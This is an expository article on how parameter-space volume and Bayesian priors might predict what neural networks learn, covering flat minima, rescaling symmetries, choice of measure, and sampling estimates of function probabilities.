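# How parameter-space volume and Bayesian measures predict what a neural network learns

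## What volume-based theories claim

A neural network usually has far more parameters than its training examples can determine, so many parameter settings fit the examples equally well but produce different outputs on other inputs. Volume-based theories are attempts to predict which kind of setting training will reach, and therefore how the trained network will behave, from the volume each kind occupies in the space of all possible settings. Closely related Bayesian theories use probability instead of volume.

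### Weights, loss and the surplus of solutions

A network's adjustable numbers are called its weights, or parameters. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) describes a network as a chain of simple layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of further weights, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every coordinate. One setting of all the weights is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension per weight.

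The loss at a point in parameter space is a single number that measures how badly the network with those weights does on the training data. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size and the gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss L increases fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of training examples. The initial weights are drawn at random from the initialisation distribution, which is usually Gaussian or uniform.

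A network with more weights than training examples is overparameterised, and fitting the training data is then a weak test of whether it has learned a general pattern. Levine cites Zhang and colleagues' result that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions, so about 2,010 weights are enough to memorise arbitrary labels for 1,000 points in ten dimensions. Yet large networks often generalise, meaning they also do well on new data from the same source.

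Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, show that the number of weights explains little about how well a model performs on new data. They used SGD to train two models on the 50,000 small training images in the CIFAR-10 dataset. One was a neural network with 269,722 weights, and the other was a linear model with 298,369 weights that took pixel values and products of pairs of pixels as input. Both reached perfect accuracy on the training images, but on test images the network scored 92% and the linear model 49%. This gap comes from their inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method favour some of the solutions that fit the training data over others.

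Neural networks have solutions that generalise badly, and some lie close to the path of ordinary training. Huang and colleagues found them by adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a second set of examples, a technique they call poisoning. On a small two-class problem, they used the poisoned loss to search near points along an ordinary training run. Near every point, they found weights with almost perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, compared with 50% for random guessing and 98.5% at the end of the ordinary run.

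### Counting the weights behind each function

One possible reason training misses the bad solutions is that fewer settings of the weights produce them than produce good ones. The parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes, is many-to-one, and some functions come from far more settings than others.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and outputs a·b·x for an input x. Each weight is an integer from −2 to 2, and all 25 settings of the two weights are equally likely. These settings produce only seven functions, one for each possible slope a·b.

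| Slope | Settings, out of 25 | Settings left if the slope cannot be negative, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | none |
| −2 | 4 | none |
| −4 | 2 | none |

A uniform distribution over the weights produces an uneven distribution over the functions. The zero function has a probability of 36%, compared with 14% if all seven functions were equally likely. This is because if either a or b is zero, the other can take any value without changing the function. Real networks have the same kind of redundancy on a larger scale. Levine gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros, which leaves the corresponding row of the preceding matrix free to change.

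Now suppose that the training data rule out negative slopes and nothing else. Seventeen settings remain, and nine of them, or 53%, compute the zero function. The relative odds of the remaining functions still depend on how many settings compute each one, so slope 0 is favored over slope 1 by 9 to 2, as it was before the data.

In the example, slope 2 gets twice as many settings as slope 1, but it does not seem to be a simpler function. The counts reflect the range of integers and the way the two weights combine. Counting alone does not guarantee simplicity bias, the tendency of random or trained networks to compute functions with short descriptions, which is a further finding about particular architectures. For real networks, *Deep lifts* (2026) credits two 2019 papers, by Valle-Pérez and colleagues and by De Palma and colleagues, with early evidence that uniform distributions on weights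 give non-uniform distributions on functions.

In Bayesian terms, the prior is the probability given to each setting before seeing the data, here 1 in 25. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if a given setting were the true one, here 1 for the settings that fit and 0 for the others. The posterior is the probability of each setting after seeing the data, and it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Many common losses are the negative logarithm of a likelihood. If L(w) is such a loss, summed over the training examples, and ρ(w) is the prior density, the posterior density is proportional to ρ(w)·e^(−L(w)). Each extra unit of loss therefore divides a setting's posterior density by about 2.7. Among settings with equal loss, the posterior density is proportional to the prior density.

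### The strong claim and the weaker one

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, state the strong volume hypothesis as: "Neural net training samples from the Bayesian posterior." If this were true, training the same network many times from fresh random weights would produce networks distributed over parameter space exactly in proportion to ρ(w)·e^(−L(w)), where ρ(w) is the prior and L(w) is the loss. Training would reach one solution more often than another with the same loss only if it had more prior probability. The architecture would explain all of generalisation, and the optimiser would only reduce the loss.

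Scherlis and Belrose start from the assumption that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, though they think it is probably false for real networks. The assumption has some basis. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with Gaussian noise added at each step, does in principle sample from the posterior if it runs for an unrealistically long time. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) covers plain SGD with a constant step size, which moves to an optimum and then bounces around it. With the right settings, the bouncing approximates a posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that SGD would behave like a Langevin sampler if its gradient noise were equally strong in all directions and the same everywhere.

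The strong claim breaks down on small scales. Scherlis and Belrose illustrate this with a toy model, which can be worked through with two weights. Let the loss be ½(x² + 4y²), a bowl four times as steeply curved along y as along x, and start from a round cloud of initial weights. Noiseless gradient descent shrinks the cloud by e^(−t) along x and by e^(−4t) along y, so the cloud is 20 times as wide along x as along y at time 1, and about 400 times at time 2. The posterior under a flat prior is only twice as wide along x, however long training lasts. Noise of equal strength in all directions would bring the cloud to the posterior's shape, but in practice SGD's noise is stronger in the steeper directions, so it does not produce that shape.

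This may not matter much for predicting behaviour, because if all the weights at the bottom of the bowl behave alike, it makes no difference where in the bowl training stopped. The weaker hypothesis therefore makes no claim about the inside of each region and only compares regions. A low-loss region is a set of weights whose loss lies below a stated threshold. The hypothesis is that the odds of training ending in one low-loss region rather than another follow the prior measure of the two regions, whatever happens inside them. An exact posterior sampler has a similar property. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* derives that such a sampler lands near a given minimum with probability proportional to the evidence for that minimum, which is the prior times the likelihood, added up over the surrounding weights. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares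 functions instead of regions, and it also makes an approximate claim, that SGD behaves "to first order" like a Bayesian optimiser.

How much could training distort the odds? Scherlis and Belrose split them into two parts. Let A and B be two regions with equally low training loss, and let μ₀ be the initialisation distribution. Write f for the density of trained networks relative to μ₀, that is, how many times likelier training has made a point than it was at the start. Then

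log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [μ₀(A) / μ₀(B)] + log [average of f over A / average of f over B].

The term with μ₀ is the volume ratio, and the term with f is the density ratio. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot be evidence for anything. The hypotheses are claims about the density ratio. Before training, f equals 1 everywhere, so the density term is zero, and under the strong hypothesis it is also zero at the end of training. Scherlis and Belrose propose a restricted version, in which the volume term is still the larger of the two at the end of training for suitable A and B.

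This claim is modest, because prior measure can correctly predict which of two behaviours is likelier and still get the odds wrong. Suppose behaviour A has a prior measure of 10^(−1000) and behaviour B has one of 10^(−1200), so the predicted odds are 10^200 to 1 in favour of A. If training favours the points of B by a factor of 10^150, A is still likelier, but the odds are only 10^50 to 1, so the prediction is off by 150 orders of magnitude. Estimating the odds, for instance to say how often a rare bad behaviour will turn up, therefore also requires the density ratio, which is the factor by which training favours the points of one behaviour over those of the other.

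The choice of volume also matters. A solution's basin of attraction is the set of initial weights from which training ends at that solution. If the initial draw is the only source of randomness, the probability of reaching a solution is, by definition, the prior measure of its basin. A volume hypothesis is therefore informative only if it concerns a volume that can be measured without training from every starting point, such as the size of the low-loss region where training ends.

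Volume differences could plausibly outweigh every other factor because parameter space has so many dimensions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that a minimum twice as flat along each of N weights takes up 2^N times the volume. A region only 10% wider in each of a million directions has about 10^41,000 times the volume.

### Two meanings of "volume hypothesis"

The literature uses "volume hypothesis" in two senses, which Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) separate in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. The first, which they attribute to Scherlis and Belrose and to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, is that the solutions training reaches should sit in larger regions of low training loss than the solutions it does not reach. The second, which they adopt, is that a large share, by volume, of all the weights with zero training error should also generalise well.

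A behaviour can occupy most of the total volume even when the largest single region belongs to a different behaviour. Suppose the networks that fit the training data generalise badly in one region of volume 1,000 and well in a million separate regions of volume 1 each. The regions that generalise well make up 99.9% of the fitting volume, so a random draw from it would almost certainly generalise. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* acknowledges that the volume hypothesis is compatible with the existence of flatter minima that training never finds, since small minima can be numerous enough to occupy more volume in total. An experiment that compares the surroundings of two trained networks therefore gives evidence about the sizes of two regions, but little about the total share of each behaviour.

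Pakman and colleagues also object to volume as a basic explanation. They call it "either tautological or ill-defined", because whether a network generalises well depends on the test data, not just the training set. They think simplicity bias is more basic, and that good solutions have large volumes because of it. The objection is fair against a theory that claims only that good solutions have large volumes. It is weaker against a prediction made by specifying the rival behaviours first and then measuring their volumes, because the measurement doesn't depend on which behaviour is the good one.

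### Where the idea came from, and its rival

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, looked for large connected regions of weights with nearly constant error, and argued on Bayesian grounds that such regions correspond to simple networks that overfit little. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) conjectured that the structure of the network separates good solutions from bad ones, and that the choice of optimiser accounts only for small differences among the good ones. Huang and colleagues recast flatness in terms of volume, arguing that a random search is more likely to hit a wide region than a narrow one and that high dimension makes the disparity enormous. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, put forward the volume hypothesis by name and tested it with optimisers that use no gradients. Meanwhile, Watanabe had developed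 singular learning theory in Bayesian statistics, where the learning coefficient replaces the number of weights. This coefficient is the exponent at which the volume of well-fitting weights shrinks as the required fit tightens. Watanabe's results are exact for Bayesian learning, but Levine calls it a central open question whether they also predict what gradient descent selects.

The rival explanation, which Pakman and colleagues call the prevailing view, is that the optimiser itself has an implicit bias. The clearest example is a 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues. When a straight line can separate two classes of points, usually many lines can, and gradient descent converges to the one with the widest margin between the classes. A sampler that picked at random among all separating lines would usually return a different one. In this case, the optimiser's path determines the solution, regardless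 of each solution's volume.

Huang and colleagues offered evidence against this view. They trained one network with thirteen different optimisers, two of which used no gradients, and every version generalised far better than the linear model. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because methods that improve a network step by step from a random start may share a bias that comparing them would not reveal.

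Guess and check draws weights at random until a draw fits all the training data. It is a cleaner test because it uses no gradients or training steps, so any preference among the solutions it finds must come from the architecture and the distribution of the draws. However, it takes a lot of computing time. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) gives a baseline chance of 1 in 2^n that a random function fits n binary labels, which is about one in four billion for 32 examples. Pakman and colleagues treat the two explanations as complementary, with a balance that depends on the amount of training data.

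### The steps of a prediction

A prediction from volume takes these steps, in this order:

1. Define the rival behaviours before measuring anything. In the integer example they might be "slope zero" and "positive slope".
2. Choose a measure on the weights. The usual choice is the initialisation distribution; the example used equal weight for all 25 settings.
3. Estimate how much of that measure each behaviour holds among the weights that fit the data. In the example the answer is 9 settings against 8. For a network of any size nobody can count, and the estimate has to come from random draws, from the surroundings of a trained network, or from the rate at which volume shrinks.
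4. Compare the rivals at the amount of training data in question, since a solution that is ahead with few examples can fall behind with many.
5. Train networks by gradient descent from many random starts, and count how often each behaviour appears.
6. Correct for the initial weights and the course of training, which is where the density ratio comes from.
7. Extend the forecast to situations absent from the training data, where solutions that looked identical during training can behave differently.

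## Defining the behaviours and choosing a measure on the weights

In the integer example, a behaviour was a slope and every setting of the weights counted once. Real networks have continuous weights and take many inputs, so someone has to decide which networks count as behaving alike and how to measure a set of weights. Both decisions can change the predicted odds.

### Three ways to draw the regions

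One way to define a behaviour is by the labels a network gives to a fixed list of inputs. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) do this for two-class image classifiers in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*. They record the network's answers, 0 or 1, for every training and test image as a string, and treat two networks as the same function if their strings match. The function probability P(f) is the total prior probability of the weights that produce the string f. With 500 training images and 1,000 test images, a perfect fit to the training set fixes 500 labels and leaves 2^1000 possible behaviours, or about 10^301.

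This definition ignores how confident a network is and how it treats inputs that are not on the list. It also counts two networks as behaving differently if they disagree on even one test label. About 3.4 × 10^41 different strings contain exactly 20 errors on 1,000 test images, so questions about accuracy need coarser groups. Pakman and colleagues sort networks by how many training images and how many test images they classify correctly, which puts networks that make different mistakes together.

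Another way to define a behaviour is by the loss. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (not the similarly titled 2025 paper), define a region around a minimum as the largest connected set of weights in which the loss stays within ε of its value at the minimum. This treats networks as alike if they do almost equally well on the training data. Such a region can contain both networks that generalise well and networks that don't, such as the bad solutions that Huang and colleagues found close to an ordinary training run. A low-loss region therefore supports a prediction about new inputs only if the networks in it also agree on those inputs.

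A connected region may also contain only some of the weight settings that produce a behaviour. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of 40 units has 40! equivalent orderings, or about 8 × 10^47. A connected region may contain just one of these copies, while P(f) includes them all. The number of copies is usually the same for the two behaviours being compared, so it usually cancels out of the odds.

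The remaining way is to compare a network's output probabilities with those of a reference network. If the reference gives the possible labels probabilities p₁, p₂, … on some input, and another network gives them q₁, q₂, …, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

D(p‖q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

The divergence is zero if the two networks agree exactly and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Scherlis and Belrose average it over a set of inputs and count a network as behaving like the reference if the average is below a threshold, usually 0.01 nats. The calculation doesn't need correct labels. However, training lowers the loss, not the divergence from a reference network, so they accept that regions defined this way are less closely connected to training than low-loss regions are.

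Two networks can choose the same label despite a large KL divergence, or different labels despite a small one. Suppose the reference gives the first of two labels a probability of 90% and another network gives it 80%. Both choose that label, but the divergence on that input is about 0.037 nats, well over the threshold. If the reference instead gives the first label 51% and the other network gives it 49%, they choose different labels, but the divergence is only 0.0008 nats.

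Averaging also hides rare differences. A divergence of 10 nats on one input in 10,000 adds only 0.001 to the average, so a network that behaves completely differently on a rare trigger can still count as the same. EleutherAI, Scherlis and Belrose's research group, mentions taking the largest difference on any input instead. That would catch the trigger, but it ignores how common each input is, and the largest difference may be infinite. EleutherAI kept the average and found no significant difference between using uniformly distributed inputs and using inputs based on the training data. That finding comes from small networks and may not carry over to a behaviour that depends on rare inputs.

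### Regions with infinite volume

If the weights a and b in the earlier network, which outputs a·b·x, can be any real numbers, then the region of weights with a slope a·b within ε of 1 has infinite area. For each positive a, b can lie anywhere in an interval of length 2ε/a. Integrating these lengths from a = 1 to a = R gives an area of 2ε·ln R, which grows without limit as R increases. The region for slopes near 2 also has infinite area, so the ratio of the two areas is undefined and can't give the odds of one behaviour against the other.

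Scherlis and Belrose ran into infinite volumes in practice. In their dataset of handwritten digits, several pixels are blank in every image used for the comparison, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting the result. This is fairly harmless because the weights without effect are the same in every network, so one can leave them out of both volumes.

Rescaling is harder to remove. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. So multiplying all the weights leading into a ReLU layer by α and dividing all the weights leading out of it by α doesn't change what the network computes.

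Dinh and colleagues prove that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the low-loss region around every minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. The proof relies on a rescaling that leaves the network's function unchanged: multiplying the weights into the hidden layer by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α. They start with a small box of weights around the minimum in which the loss is nearly constant. If n₁ weights lead into the hidden layer and n₂ lead out, rescaling multiplies the volume of the box by α^(n₁−n₂). With 784 inputs, 40 hidden units and one output, n₁ is 31,360 and n₂ is 40, so doubling α multiplies the volume by about 10^9,428. If n₁ equals n₂, the volume of the box stays the same, but repeated rescaling produces infinitely many boxes that do not overlap. The total volume is infinite in both cases, so plain volume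 cannot distinguish minima that generalise from minima that don't.

### Finite volumes that depend on the cut-off

The obvious fix is to limit the size of the weights, say by requiring a and b to lie between −R and R. For small ε, the strip around a positive slope s then has an area of about 4ε·ln(R²/s). When both weights are positive, a must lie between s/R and R for b to be at most R, and pairs of negative weights double the area.

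At R = 10, the areas for slopes 1 and 2 are in the ratio ln 100 to ln 50, or about 1.18 to 1, so slope 1 is favoured. As R grows, both areas grow but their difference stays at 4ε·ln 2, so their ratio tends to 1 and the preference for slope 1 shrinks towards zero.

A probability distribution over the weights avoids infinite volumes without a sharp cut-off, because its total probability is 1. If a and b are independent standard normal variables, values of the slope ab near 1 are about 3.7 times as probable as values near 2. But the width chosen for the normal distribution matters at least as much as where the edge of the square is placed.

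| Measure on a and b | Odds of a slope near 1 against a slope near 2 |
|---|---|
| Uniform on a square with R = 2 | 2.0 to 1 |
| Uniform on a square with R = 10 | 1.18 to 1 |
| Uniform on a square with R = 1,000 | 1.05 to 1 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 76 to 1 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 3.7 to 1 |
| Normal, standard deviation 2 | 1.7 to 1 |

Every measure in the table makes the smaller slope more likely, but the odds depend on which measure is used.

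### Volumes that depend on the coordinates

A bounded parameter space still leaves the question of coordinates. Suppose a network has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, and shows behaviour A whenever θ is below 0.1. A uniform measure on θ gives A a probability of 10%. Someone else might describe the same network by φ = √θ, which also runs from 0 to 1. Behaviour A then holds whenever φ is below √0.1, and a uniform measure on φ gives it about 32%. The network is the same in both descriptions, and nothing in its behaviour says which of the two parameters should be uniform. (A measure over an agent's possible goals would face the same question.)

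The two answers differ because they come from two different distributions. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) explains that results stay consistent if the measure changes along with the coordinates. The uniform distribution on θ then becomes a distribution on φ with density 2φ, which still gives behaviour A a probability of 10%. Results become inconsistent when someone changes the coordinates but keeps the old measuring rule.

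A network's estimated Bayesian evidence can change with the coordinates used to describe its weights, unless the calculation corrects for the change. In one experiment, the logarithm of the evidence for a trained network was about −213 in the usual coordinates. The same network was then rewritten with weight normalisation, which describes each group of weights by a length and a direction. Without the correction, the logarithm fell to about −227. The evidence had dropped by a factor of more than a million, although the network's outputs were the same. Comparing two models written in different coordinates without this correction could therefore pick the wrong one.

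Kristiadi and colleagues' rule keeps a chosen measure consistent, but it doesn't determine which measure to choose. One candidate for an objective choice is the Jeffreys prior, which measures volume by how much the network's output probabilities change when the weights change. In an overparameterised network, some changes to the weights don't affect the outputs, so the matrix used to compute the Jeffreys prior is singular and the prior's density is zero. In the a·b example, the density is zero everywhere because the weights can always move along a curve of constant slope, so every region has zero volume. The learning coefficient avoids the dependence on coordinates because it is an exponent that stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

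### Rescaling and the replies to Dinh and colleagues

Dinh and colleagues were more broadly challenging the idea that flat minima generalise better. Many studies measure flatness by curvature, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the loss in the a·b example is ½(ab − 1)², the largest curvature wherever ab = 1 is a² + b². This is 2 at the point (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), even though both points give the same slope, 1.

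For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest curvature is arbitrarily large. They accept that the minima that generalise well have tended to be flatter in experiments, but argue that flatness cannot explain this unless its definition accounts for rescaling and the choice of coordinates.

Some replies correct the measure of curvature. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature of a layer by the squared size of its weights. In the example, the curvature along a is b², and multiplying it by a² gives (ab)², which equals 1 at every minimum. Zhang and colleagues point out that such corrections work when the whole layer is rescaled by one factor, but that rescaling each neuron separately can still change the result. *Relative Flatness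 and Generalization* (2020) proves that its measure for a layer stays the same when each row of the layer's weight matrix is rescaled by its own factor.

Other replies remove the redundancy before measuring anything, by treating all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point in what mathematicians call a quotient space. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) describes this approach as established and credits it to a 2022 paper by Pittorino and colleagues. According to *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026), they normalised the hidden units and matched up networks that differed only in the order of their units, then studied the flat regions that were left. For shallow networks, *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) defines the length of a small step in the quotient space as the change it makes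 to the outputs on a sample of data. The approach is harder to apply to larger architectures, because one has to know all their symmetries first. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes recent work arguing that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have symmetries beyond rescaling.

A quotient space works well for measuring flatness, but it can remove the differences in volume between functions that a volume theory relies on. In the integer example, slope 0 was the most likely because nine settings produced it. If we merge all the settings that compute the same slope into one point, each of the seven slopes counts once and the preference for 0 disappears. Removing only the rescaling symmetry discards less and still eliminates the infinite strips. But in the a·b example with real weights, this leaves almost nothing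 except the slope, and we still have to choose a measure on slopes.

*On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) objects that Dinh and colleagues measured flatness before and after a change of coordinates against the same background space, when each measurement should refer to its own parameter space. This objection is close to Kristiadi and colleagues' position, and it answers the examples in which the coordinates change. It does not remove the problem with (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), which are two points in the same space and coordinate system. Kristiadi and colleagues explicitly leave symmetries of this kind to future work.

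Zhang and colleagues reply that P(f) adds up the prior over every weight setting that computes f, so moving a trained network between these settings cannot change P(f). They tested this on a small network trained on 500 images of handwritten digits. Long after the network had reached zero training error, they rescaled its weights by a factor of 5.9. Sharpness jumped, but log P(f) stayed the same at that moment. The steep gradients then briefly pushed SGD onto other functions, before it returned to almost the same function and the same log P(f). Before the rescaling, sharpness had also been falling for hundreds of passes through the data while the function stayed the same.

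The reply works for P(f) but not for the volume around a single network. Under a standard normal prior, the point (1, 1) has about 10^21 times the density of the point (10, 0.1). Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, find the same problem in guarantees on test error that depend on the KL divergence between the distribution of trained weights and the prior. For a ReLU network with one hidden neuron and a normal prior, rescaling can make this divergence arbitrarily large without changing any output. A local measurement therefore depends on which of the equivalent settings training reached.

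### What each choice of measure assumes

The most common remedy is to use the initialisation distribution as the prior. This gives every region a finite measure and ties the measure to the distribution from which the experimenter sampled the starting weights. Scherlis and Belrose adopt it for both reasons. This choice assumes that the initialisation distribution is still relevant to where the weights end up after training. As the table shows, the width of the distribution can change the odds a great deal, so two laboratories that initialise the same architecture differently should expect different predictions.

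The shape of the distribution also matters. EleutherAI initialised its networks with the default in the PyTorch software library, a uniform distribution that narrows as the number of inputs to a layer grows. Under a uniform prior, any weight outside the initial range has zero probability, and training can easily move weights outside it, so every rival behaviour might have zero probability near the trained network. EleutherAI instead measured its volumes with a normal distribution centred on zero, the centre of the initial weights, and noted that work on learning coefficients centres it on the trained network. Centring on the trained network measures how much room there is nearby but ignores how likely a random draw is to land in that part of the space.

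Weight decay suggests a different prior. It adds ½γ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which is equivalent to assuming a normal prior with variance 1/γ. This prior is a natural choice if training uses weight decay, though it may not match the initialisation. Without weight decay, it has no basis in the training procedure. In the a·b example, if the weights start with a standard deviation of 1 and then train with γ = 4, there are two candidate priors. One gives odds of 3.7 to 1 and the other 76 to 1. A sampler that ran for long enough would no longer depend on its starting point and would follow the weight-decay prior. Ordinary training may stop well before that, so the right choice depends on how long training lasts.

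Counting the stored weight settings that produce each behaviour also involves choosing a measure. The count is finite because a computer stores each weight with a limited number of bits. Floating-point numbers are denser near zero, with as many between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, so counting each one equally roughly amounts to a uniform measure on the logarithm of the weight. For the strips around slopes 1 and 2, this gives odds of about 2 to 1. This measure also assumes that training is as likely to use a weight between 0.0001 and 0.0002 as one between 1 and 2, which seems hard to justify.

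Pakman and colleagues avoid the problem of infinite volume by studying networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1. A network with N weights has exactly 2^N settings, each counted once, and no continuous rescaling is possible. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that such networks differ from typical ones, which have continuous weights, so applying their results to ordinary training requires a further argument.

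The last option is to measure functions instead of weights. Rouchouse and colleagues consider this ideal, because a guarantee about predictions should depend only on the functions the network computes, but intractable in practice. As a compromise, they describe each network by the products of the weights along its paths and the signs of the weights, both of which rescaling leaves unchanged. Even that is hard to compute, because a product of normally distributed weights is not normally distributed. They can compute the smallest divergence obtainable by rescaling the prior and the trained distribution, which was typically about a quarter of the original divergence.

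Rouchouse and colleagues obtain a measure on functions by starting with a distribution on the weights and asking how often each function appears. Zhang and colleagues define P(f) the same way. The result doesn't depend on which of several equivalent weight settings training reached, but it still depends on the prior on the weights. Choosing a distribution on functions directly would avoid the weights, but then the architecture would no longer explain why some functions are more probable than others.

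The initialisation distribution seems the best default measure for predicting the result of training, because the experimenter knows it exactly and can vary it. If doubling or halving its width reverses the predicted odds but doesn't change what the trained networks do, then volume under this distribution is not a useful predictor of what they learn.

### Is volume "tautological or ill-defined"?

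These choices give some support to Pakman and colleagues' objection to volume as a basic explanation. Its two halves need different answers.

"Ill-defined" refers to the phrase "generalises well". With two classes, a network that scores 90% on a test set would score 10% if someone flipped every test label. The network and the volume around it would be the same, but the network would now count as generalising badly. A claim that most of the fitting volume generalises is therefore incomplete unless we specify the test data, and doing so answers this part of the objection.

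Gradient descent does not draw at random from the weights that fit, so the claim that its results follow the prior measure could be false. Pakman and colleagues test this claim by comparing gradient descent with random sampling. The charge of tautology would apply if training were a random draw, because "most fitting weights generalise" and "training usually generalises" would then be the same claim, and neither could explain the other.

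Measuring the volume of each behaviour doesn't explain why one has more than another. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already raised this objection to arguments from flatness, which don't explain why solutions differ so much in flatness or volume. Pakman and colleagues prefer simplicity bias because it is a well-defined property of the probabilities that random weights give to functions.

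Pakman and colleagues are right that volume needs explaining, but simplicity bias also depends on the choice of measure. The probabilities of functions come from a distribution on the weights, so they change when that distribution changes. They cite work by Mingard and colleagues in which putting random networks into a more "chaotic" regime weakened the bias and harmed generalisation. Simplicity bias also requires a definition of simplicity, which isn't needed to compare two volumes directly.

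### What a volume claim must state

A complete claim about the a·b example would be: "If a and b are independent standard normal variables, slopes within 0.01 of 1 are about 3.7 times as probable as slopes within 0.01 of 2." For a real network, a claim has to state:

1. **The behaviours.** This includes the inputs on which it compares networks, the rule for calling two networks alike, and any threshold. If the claim is about generalisation, it also needs the correct labels for the test data.
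2. **The extent of the region.** It may be every setting with the behaviour, one connected piece, or only the surroundings of one trained network.
3. **The measure.** For a normal distribution this means the centre and the width for each layer, and for a uniform measure the coordinates and the cut-off.
4. **The link to training.** The claim should say whether the measure is the actual initialisation distribution, the prior implied by weight decay, or a convenient substitute.
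5. **The treatment of symmetries.** Counting all reordered and rescaled copies can give a different answer from counting one.
6. **The sensitivity of the result.** It should report the odds under at least one other reasonable measure and one other threshold, and say whether the favoured behaviour stays the same.

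## Estimating how often random weights produce each function

If a behaviour is a string of labels and the measure is the initialisation distribution, the quantity to estimate is the function probability P(f). It can be written as an integral over the weights:

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(w) = f] ρ(w) dw

Here N(w) is the function that the network computes with weights w, and ρ(w) is the density of the initialisation distribution. The term 1[N(w) = f] equals 1 if the network computes f and 0 otherwise. In the integer example, the integral is the number of settings that compute f, divided by 25.

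Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, turn this prior into a posterior by conditioning on zero training error. For a training set S, Bayes' rule gives

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all the functions that fit. P(S) is also the probability that a single random draw of the weights fits the whole training set, so guess and check needs 1/P(S) draws on average. As in the integer example, the odds between two fitting functions stay the same, so any bias in the prior passes to the posterior. This posterior describes guess and check exactly, and gradient descent only approximately.

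### Counting random draws

The most direct estimate of P(f) is the fraction of random weight settings that compute f. This only works if the same functions keep coming up, which requires a small task. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, first released in 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis used Boolean functions of seven inputs. Each function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and about 2,000 weights, and could express almost all of these functions. Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew 10^10 settings of the weights for their largest sample and 10^7 for each of the others.

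In 10^10 draws, some functions came up so often that the estimated probabilities spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of even one function repeating would be about 1.5 × 10^(−19). When Valle-Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least common, the probability at rank r was close to 1/(r·ln 2^128), or about 1/(89r). This is Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank. The formula gives the most common function a probability of 1.1% and the rarest about 3 × 10^(−41). Their estimate that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude depends on the formula holding for all 2^128 ranks, since 10^10 draws can cover at most ten orders.

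If a function appears k times, the estimate of its probability has a relative sampling error of about 1/√k, so 100 appearances give an error of roughly 10%. A function seen once in N draws gets an estimate of 1/N, which is far too high if the function is one of a vast number of much rarer functions, at least one of which was bound to turn up. Valle-Pérez and colleagues left functions that appeared only once out of most of their plots.

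Normal and uniform distributions of several widths gave almost the same curve. The labels here depend only on the sign of the output. If we ignore the constants added in each layer, multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by a positive number can't change that sign, so the width of a normal distribution makes no difference. The width changed the odds so much in the a·b example because the slope a·b does change with the scale of the weights.

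### The Gaussian-process approximation

A set of 1,000 images has far too many possible labellings to count by sampling. Very wide networks allow a calculation instead. A network's output on one input is a sum of contributions from its last hidden layer. If the weights are independent and random, this sum approaches a normal distribution as the layers become wider. The outputs y on several inputs approach a joint normal distribution, with density proportional to

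exp(−½ yᵀK⁻¹y).

Each entry of the matrix K measures how strongly the outputs on two inputs vary together. K depends on the inputs, the architecture and the widths of the weight distributions. A random function is a Gaussian process if its values on every finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution.

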